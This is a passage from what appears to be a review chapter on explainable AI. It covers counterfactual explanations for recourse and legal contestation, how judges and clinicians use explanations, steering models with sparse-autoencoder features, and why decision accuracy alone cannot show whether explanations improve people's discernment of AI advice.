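A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the success rate. When the counterfactual conflicted with the timetable, it led to significantly slower plans, because most people followed it exactly. Reason codes gave people less information but left them more room to improvise. The model weighted the four skills at 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so one star in the most important skill was worth as much as one star in each of the next two. Participants didn't know these weights, but they could guess from the order of the skills that courses in the second and third might replace a course in the first that came too late.

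Showing people two counterfactuals raised the success rate significantly. It also helped when only one fitted a two-semester timetable, because people usually chose that one. But when both were slow, people rarely looked for another plan. One participant concluded that the student would come close to eviction whatever they did, although a faster plan existed.

The researchers designed the timetables to create this conflict, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can mislead people in this way but not how often they do. Participants were also planning for invented students, and people planning their own lives might notice sooner that the advice didn't suit them. These limitations cast less doubt on the finding about preferences. In all three experiments, about three-quarters of people preferred the more detailed explanation, even though it led to slower plans whenever it conflicted with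 the timetable.

Ranges, like the interval counterfactuals in the house-price experiment, are another way to give people more flexibility. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people explanations of refused loans that gave either an exact target or a range. People who saw ranges did significantly better on questions about how the system would decide, felt they understood it better and answered more confidently. Using numbers, sentences or pictures affected how fast people answered but not how well they understood. The study tested understanding rather than plans, so it's still unclear whether ranges would have helped the career counsellors.

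### Grounds for contesting a decision

An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong may want to challenge it instead of changing anything. König and colleagues argue that this requires a different kind of explanation. Advice on recourse can be selective, but it has to be right about how the world works, for example about what makes people likely to repay. An explanation for contesting a decision has to be more complete and reflect the model's actual reasons, including bad ones.

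In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated their credit as too poor. EU data protection law gives people in this position a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court held that they must receive a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessor actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people need to understand the explanation to challenge the decision. If the assessor objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the person's right to an explanation against the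 assessor's interest in secrecy.

The ruling therefore requires both understandability and fidelity. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. Whether that would give someone grounds for a challenge depends on which data the explanation mentions. If the lender has recorded the refused applicant's income as 36 when it is really 41, the applicant can see the mistake from the sentence "If your income had been 40, the model would have approved your application." But if the lender has recorded a 16-year-old account as 3 years old, the same sentence gives the applicant no reason to check the account, and they may spend a year trying to earn more when they already qualify.

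### What decision-makers do with explanations

People who make decisions about others usually can't act on a counterfactual by changing the case. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, observed this with eight US state judges who worked in places that use a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The judges thought aloud as they chose release conditions for invented defendants. They first saw the defendant's record and the tool's recommendation, then changes to the record that would have altered the recommendation, such as one fewer missed court date.

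The judges at first took these changes for facts. One thought the defendant's record had been updated, and several were confused that some changes made the recommendation stricter and others more lenient, since these could not both be true of the same person. This mistake could be dangerous in practice, because a judge might detain someone over a hypothetical conviction. After four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of the remaining four judges could then explain them correctly, but the misreadings continued during the cases.

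Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. The researchers had hoped that judges would use the counterfactuals to learn about the tool, for instance by trusting it less if a minor change had a large effect. Only one judge described doing anything like this, and said that a jump of several steps would raise doubts about "the underlying math".

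Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the eight judges ignored the counterfactuals partly because of their legal training. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but that question is about a person's choices, not a scoring tool. The sample is too small to show how common it is for judges to ignore counterfactuals, and the study did not measure whether doing so made their decisions worse. It does show that experienced professionals can understand an explanation and still see no reason to act on it.

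In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers to find out what information they would act on. The doctors imagined using an AI that recommended drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that placed students in courses. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take using that information. It included the variables behind a recommendation, as well as who had built the system, what colleagues had decided in similar cases and how to report an error.

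Participants most often mentioned information from outside sources, such as medical guidelines or state teaching standards. They wanted to compare it with the AI's output, but an explanation of the model alone, however faithful, would not contain this information. Information about how to get help with the system led to the most actions in the outside world, such as contacting other people. Participants also wanted to know how soon they would get an answer. A teacher who had to wait a semester for a correction would already have placed the student in the wrong class.

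Most of the actions were mental. The researchers counted 2,190 mentions of actions such as comparing options, setting expectations or trusting the system more, compared with 270 of actions in the outside world and 200 of actions within the software. They include mental actions because these shape what people do next. But if trusting a system more counts as an action, almost any persuasive explanation is actionable, including one that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong dose. The catalogue is more useful as a list of things to test. For example, a designer who expects an explanation to make doctors consult a pharmacist can check whether they do. The interviews can't show what people would actually do, because participants were describing how they would use a mock-up.

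In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people made better choices after reading informative explanations than after reading empty ones. The benefit over no explanation is less clear. The group without explanations missed the best age by 2.87 years on average and the informative group missed it by 2.52, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.073). But the informative group earned significantly higher bonuses (p = 0.036).

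The two measures can differ because each year of error reduced the bonus by a quarter of the maximum, so an error of four years earned nothing, the same as a much larger one. Empty explanations, which only sounded like reasons, did not help people make later decisions. Results with them were equivalent to results with no explanation on both measures, within margins of half a year and a tenth of the maximum bonus.

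The informative explanations contained rules people could reuse in later cases. The counterfactuals the judges saw contained facts about the scoring tool, and a judge would have had to work out what they meant for a decision about a person.

### Describing a model and changing it

Even developers, who can act on the model itself, may understand an explanation without learning how to change the model's behavior. One popular approach is to describe each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model by the texts that activate it. Developers can then try to steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature. Suppose a company wants its customer service model to stop promising refunds, and finds a feature that is active whenever a text mentions refunds. Even if that description is accurate, weakening the feature could change nothing, because it may only record what the customer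 has asked about while other features determine the reply.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature one score for how well it captured patterns in the input and another for how much it affected the output in an understandable way. Few features scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better when they discarded features with little effect on the output. Developers who choose features by their descriptions alone are therefore likely to pick many that don't do what they want.

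*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared methods for detecting concepts in a language model's activity with methods for steering it. Among the best detectors was a very simple method, which takes the average activity on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. But for steering, nothing worked as well as writing an instruction in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks.

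A feature that doesn't steer the model's output may still be useful. In the audit described earlier, feature descriptions helped an auditor recognise a model trained on toxic comments, and this did not require changing the output. But a developer who wants to change the output has to test each feature by altering it and seeing what the model does.

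## What decision accuracy can and cannot show about an explanation

Many experiments on AI advice mainly measure the share of final decisions that people got right. If an explanation raises this share, people may have become better at judging the AI's advice, or they may simply be following more of it, and the share alone does not show which.

### Two ways to raise accuracy

Suppose a loan officer sees an AI's recommendation and then approves or refuses the application. The officer follows the AI if their decision matches the recommendation and overrules it otherwise. With only two options, overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer. A decision is therefore correct if the AI is right and the officer follows it, or if the AI is wrong and the officer overrules it:

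accuracy = P(AI right) × P(follow | AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(overrule | AI wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, officers follow 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong, so they make the correct decision 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The table compares them with officers who see one of two hypothetical explanations. Explanation A makes all the advice more persuasive, while explanation B helps officers tell right advice from wrong.

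| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Overrules wrong advice | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 62% | 74% | 72% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 55% of the time | 52% | 54% | 68% |

With the better AI, Explanation A leads to more accurate decisions than B, even though officers who see A have no discernment. With the weaker AI, decisions are 14 points more accurate with B. Decisions are equally accurate with either explanation when the AI is right about 77% of the time.

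We can see why by rearranging the formula. Let q be the AI's accuracy, F the share of all its advice that people follow, and D their discernment. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)F + 2q(1 − q)D

When q is 0.8, following the advice 10 points more often adds 6 points to accuracy, while raising discernment by 10 points adds only 3.2. When q is 0.55, the same changes add 1 point and about 5 points. As the AI gets better, accuracy depends more on how often people follow it and less on how well they notice its mistakes.

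Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that when people follow advice without discernment, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share they follow. They also give an example in which accuracy rises while discernment gets worse. An AI is right 70% of the time. People who follow half of its advice without discernment are right 50% of the time. One intervention makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90%, including all the wrong advice, so whenever they overrule the AI they are mistaken. Both raise accuracy to 60%.

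People also come close to following AI advice blindly in real experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people saw explanations from an AI that was right about 67% of the time. Their figures imply that, with one kind of explanation, people followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. Yet 61.5% of these people's decisions were correct, which sounds better than guessing.

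When there are more than two options, someone can overrule wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer, so the formula's second term has to be multiplied by the probability that a person who overrules wrong advice picks the right alternative. An explanation could make people suspicious of bad advice without raising accuracy if they don't know what to choose instead.

### What it means to beat the AI, or fail to

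One way to look for discernment is to compare the accuracy of people who have the AI's advice with that of the AI alone. People without discernment can't be expected to beat the AI, because each time they overrule it, they are more likely to reject a right answer than correct a wrong one. To beat the AI, people must correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. In 100 decisions with explanation B, officers correct 12 of the AI's errors but reject 20 right answers, so they score 72%, while the AI alone would score 80%.

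In a short experiment, people can make more correct decisions than the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows 7 of 10 recommendations at random has an 18% chance of beating an AI that gets 7 right. The chance can be higher when people follow almost every recommendation. If an AI gets 60 of 100 decisions right, someone who follows 95 of its recommendations at random has about a 31% chance of beating it.

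Failing to beat the AI is also weak evidence that people can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who corrects all 10 errors but also rejects 12 of the right recommendations makes 88 correct decisions, fewer than the AI, despite following 87% of its right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show that nobody who follows less than 80% of this AI's advice can do better than the AI alone, however well they choose what to follow.

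### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Someone who often accepts wrong advice may be following the AI too often, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two sources of loss. They measure how often a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

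Suppose an officer and an AI disagree on 100 applications. Fifty are routine, and the AI is right about 45 of them. The other 50 are unusual, and the AI is right about 15. The officer adopts the AI's answer in 40 of the routine cases and 30 of the unusual ones, picking the cases at random within each group.

| Policy | Correct, routine | Correct, unusual | Correct, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 45 | 15 | 60 |
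| Never follow the AI | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Follow it in routine cases only | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Follow it 70 times, in the best cases | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| The officer's actual choices | 37 | 23 | 60 |

The ideal reasoner follows the AI 50 times and gets 80 cases right. The officer follows it 70 times, and anyone who follows it that often can get at most 72 right. The officer therefore loses 8 correct decisions by following the AI too often, which Guo, Wu and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and another 12 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide both by 20, the most that anyone could gain from choosing case by case (80 − 60), to get losses of 0.4 and 0.6.

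The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might reduce reliance loss, but only information that distinguishes routine from unusual cases can remove the discrimination loss. The researchers reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and found that people followed the AI more than the ideal reasoner would, but that this caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

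The size of that loss is uncertain because the researchers' main calculation assumes that the ideal reasoner already knows the outcomes in the data, which sets an unrealistically high standard. They report that their conclusions also held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem.

Their third reanalysis suggests that accuracy can also miss improvements in probability estimates. In an experiment on rearrest, people gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. With the AI's help, their probabilities scored better than those of people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions did about the same. If an explanation moves someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, the estimate may be much better, but the yes-or-no answer, and therefore the accuracy score, stays the same.

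### Accuracy gains from random highlighting

Blind following pays most when the AI is much better than the people it advises. Suppose someone who is right with probability h on their own replaces a random share s of their answers with those of an AI that is right with probability q. Their accuracy changes by

s × (q − h)

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People would therefore gain 3.6 points of accuracy for every additional 10% of reviews, chosen at random, on which they copied the AI's answer.

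As a control, Lai and Tan's study included heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the results to calculate each explanation's behavioural value, measured here in accuracy.

| Explanation shown with the AI's prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the words that influenced the AI | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
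| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The random heatmaps contained no information about the model, yet people who saw them gained 70% as much accuracy as people who saw real ones. Copying a further 20% of answers from the AI would be enough to produce a gain of 0.07. More copying would also fit Lai and Tan's original results, in which ranking the conditions by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by how often people accepted the AI's advice. People may also have read the reviews more carefully when some words stood out, which would be a real benefit but would not depend on which words the AI had used.

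The difference between real and random heatmaps is 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.08 if we treat the estimates as independent. The interval would be somewhat narrower if both groups shared a comparison group. The real heatmaps may have had a worthwhile advantage or none, so the overlap between the two groups' intervals doesn't show that they are equally good. Without the random heatmaps, a reader would probably have credited the whole gain of 0.10 to what the real heatmaps revealed about the model.

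Guo, Wu and colleagues consider this task poorly suited to studying how people and AI complement each other. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal reasoner could gain little by choosing between their answers case by case instead of always following the AI.

### When accuracy stays the same

Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test, so they selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering four-option LSAT questions. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In each task, one group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. The explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words or phrases that a researcher had chosen, while those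 for the LSAT questions were short written arguments.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, so copying the AI's advice at random could have gained them at most 2 points. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, so they must have been able to tell some of its right advice from wrong. Adding highlights that supported the recommendation gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Across all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence.

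On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations supporting the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score despite being very different in size, because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on only 8. One more correct decision among the 42 offsets one more mistake among the 8, but the first raises accuracy in its group by 2.4 percentage points, while the second lowers accuracy in its group by 12.5. A small benefit when the AI is right can therefore hide a large increase in overreliance.

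The book reviews were an exception, because explanations supporting the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong, compared with showing its confidence alone. Participants learned the correct answer after each case, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they found most of the AI's errors easy to spot and learned to rely on it less. So explanations do not always make people more likely to accept wrong advice, and the effect may depend on whether people and the AI make mistakes on the same cases.

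Unchanged accuracy can also mean that an explanation contained no useful new information. When Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the book and beer reviews, the estimated effects of explanations on accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. They calculated that most of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what was already in the decisions people made without explanations. They argue that researchers could have predicted this result from a pilot study without explanations. Researchers can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether explanations added nothing or had a benefit and a harm that cancelled out. The effects did cancel out in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on predicting crime, where counterfactuals helped people with the model's errors but left overall accuracy about the same.

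### Skills that remain when the AI is gone

Some benefits appear only after people stop using the AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Everyone made 5 choices without help, then 14 for which most groups received advice from a simulated AI, then 5 more without help. The AI recommended the best exercise about 71% of the time.

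One group saw ordinary explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's recommendation. Another saw contrastive explanations, which compared the recommendation with the exercise that a second model predicted most people would choose. For example, the AI recommended pilates for a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates was better for flexibility.

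| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the middle stage | about 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 58% | 58% |
| Correct choices afterwards, without help | 32% | 39% | 47% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations later did significantly better on their own than people who had seen ordinary ones (p = 0.02). Anyone who compared only decisions made with the AI would have missed this difference. People's ratings of their own competence would not have shown it either, because they were unrelated to how much people had learned.

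The claim that this learning did not reduce accuracy is less certain. The difference between 56% and 58% was not significant, but its 95% interval ranges from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10, so a modest loss is possible. The final test also followed immediately, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit lasts.

People in this experiment learned how to choose exercises, not how the AI worked. The experiment also shows why noticing wrong advice may not be enough when there are many options. When the AI was wrong, people with its help found the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. Those with AI help overruled the wrong advice in about 43% of cases, so only about a third of those overrulings led to the best exercise. The contrastive explanations could hardly have helped, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative they showed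 was wrong too.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, with many experiments contributing several conditions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as studies.

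People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. When people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Showing people explanations made no significant difference.

This is good evidence against expecting explanations in general to improve decisions, but it doesn't show that every explanation is useless. The researchers estimate that about 98% of the variation in how human-AI combinations performed, compared with the better of the human or AI alone, reflected real differences rather than chance. An average over such different tasks and explanations can easily hide some that help and others that harm. And because the studies measured overall performance, people could have become better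 at handling correct advice and worse at handling wrong advice, or the reverse, with no change in the result.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that some of this variation may be related to whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When the AI gave explanations, person and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations with this feedback, and fell short by 0.31 without it. The 95% interval for the difference between these two estimates runs from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

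The idea is plausible, because people who never find out which advice was wrong have little chance to learn what an explanation of wrong advice looks like. But only 24 of the 172 effect sizes with explanations came from conditions with feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues accept that their results are correlational. They also tested whether people and AI together beat either alone, not whether explanations help. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case. People who saw explanations beat both the AI alone and people alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's confidence.

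### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy is still a valid measure of decisions. A lender whose AI is right 80% of the time makes 74 correct decisions out of 100 with explanation A and 72 with explanation B. If the lender cares only about the number of correct decisions, A is better, whatever the reason for the difference. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for measuring the accuracy of people and AI together: it shows whether combining them is worthwhile, simpler proxy tasks can be misleading, and better decisions are one of the main reasons people give for wanting explanations.

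*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, takes the stricter view that people who accept everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying with it, so their reliance is not appropriate even if they perform well. A defender of accuracy could reply that complying is best if the AI outperforms the person on every kind of case the person can recognise. But an explanation would then be an odd way to get people to comply, since the lender could tell its officers to follow the AI, or let it decide alone, and get 80 correct decisions instead of 74. Accuracy with A matters most to a lender that must leave the final decision to a person, perhaps for legal reasons, and has no simpler way to get its officers to follow the AI more often.

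The defence of accuracy also depends on the experiment matching real use in the task, the consequences of errors and how often the AI is wrong.

The task includes who does it, what they know and how much time they have. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and participants in studies may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. An explanation that helps crowd workers judge beer reviews may not help an experienced loan officer who has ten minutes per file.

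Costs can reverse the ranking of A and B even if the AI's accuracy stays the same. In 100 decisions, officers with explanation A reject 8 pieces of right advice and follow 18 pieces of wrong advice. With B, they reject 20 and follow 8. A leads to fewer mistakes, 26 against 28, but B costs less if following wrong advice costs more than 1.2 times as much as rejecting right advice. Real costs often depend instead on the type of wrong decision, such as approving a bad loan or refusing a good one. This was the case for the fraud analysts, who were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most money with it.

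Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the Fβ score when the two mistakes matter unequally:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of followed advice that was right, and recall is the share of right advice that people followed. A β below 1 gives precision more weight, which penalises following wrong advice more than rejecting right advice. Explanation A scores higher than B when β = 1 (0.85 against 0.81), but lower when β = 0.5 (0.82 against 0.85).

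Researchers often choose the AI's error rate in an experiment. Bansal and colleagues picked reviews so that the AI would be right 84% of the time, and Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues programmed their AI's mistakes. Even if the rate matches real use at first, it may change when the lender updates the model or begins to serve a different group of applicants. If the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, decisions are correct 66% of the time with explanation A and 70.5% with B. The original accuracy scores alone would not have shown the lender that the ranking might change.

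### What a study should report

Researchers can let readers make this calculation by reporting overall accuracy, how often people followed right advice and how often they overruled wrong advice. Readers can then put their own AI's error rate and their own costs into the formula. The result will be approximate because people may behave differently with a different AI. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to follow highly accurate AI too much and less accurate AI too little. When there are more than two options, researchers also need to report how often people found the right answer after overruling wrong advice.

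Measuring how often people overrule wrong advice requires enough cases where the AI is wrong. To have 80% power to detect a change from 45% to 55% in that rate, a study needs about 400 such cases in each group. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means about 4,000 decisions per group, and more if each person makes several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Researchers can save time by including extra errors and adjusting the results to the AI's actual error rate, but participants who notice the extra errors may become more suspicious than they would be in real use.

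A study should also have a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. If researchers only compare people who have both with people who have neither, they can't tell which made the difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. It also recommends measuring error recovery as well as confidence and trust. But if a staged design asks people for their own answer first, this can affect their later decisions. In an image-labelling study that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed it less and were less accurate overall. Adding a group that sees everything at once would show whether the stages had changed people's decisions.

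Another group should see an empty explanation that looks as much like the real one as possible, such as a random heatmap or the placebic reasons in the Social Security experiment. The difference between no explanation and an empty one measures the effect of showing something, and the difference between the empty and real explanations measures the effect of the real explanation's content. In the hotel review study, these differences were 0.07 and 0.03. If the real explanation is no better than the empty one, the researchers have no evidence that the method behind it contributes anything.

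To show how much improvement was possible, researchers should report at least the accuracy of people alone and of the AI alone. The gap between them shows how much people could gain by copying the AI's answers at random. Researchers can also estimate what an ideal reasoner could achieve, which shows the most anyone could gain by choosing well when to follow the AI. If an ideal reasoner could have gained only 3 points, a rise of 2 means a lot, unless random copying could have produced it.

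Researchers who claim that people understood the model, or that the explanation was faithful to it, have to test those claims separately. They can test understanding with forward simulation, and skill at the task by asking people to decide new cases without the AI. Fidelity requires tests on the model itself. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations show why decision accuracy can't replace such tests. A researcher adapted the arguments for correct answers from a test preparation book and wrote those for the other options by hand. The arguments therefore did not describe how the AI reached its answers, yet they affected people's decisions in much the same way as the highlights computed from the AI that judged the beer reviews.
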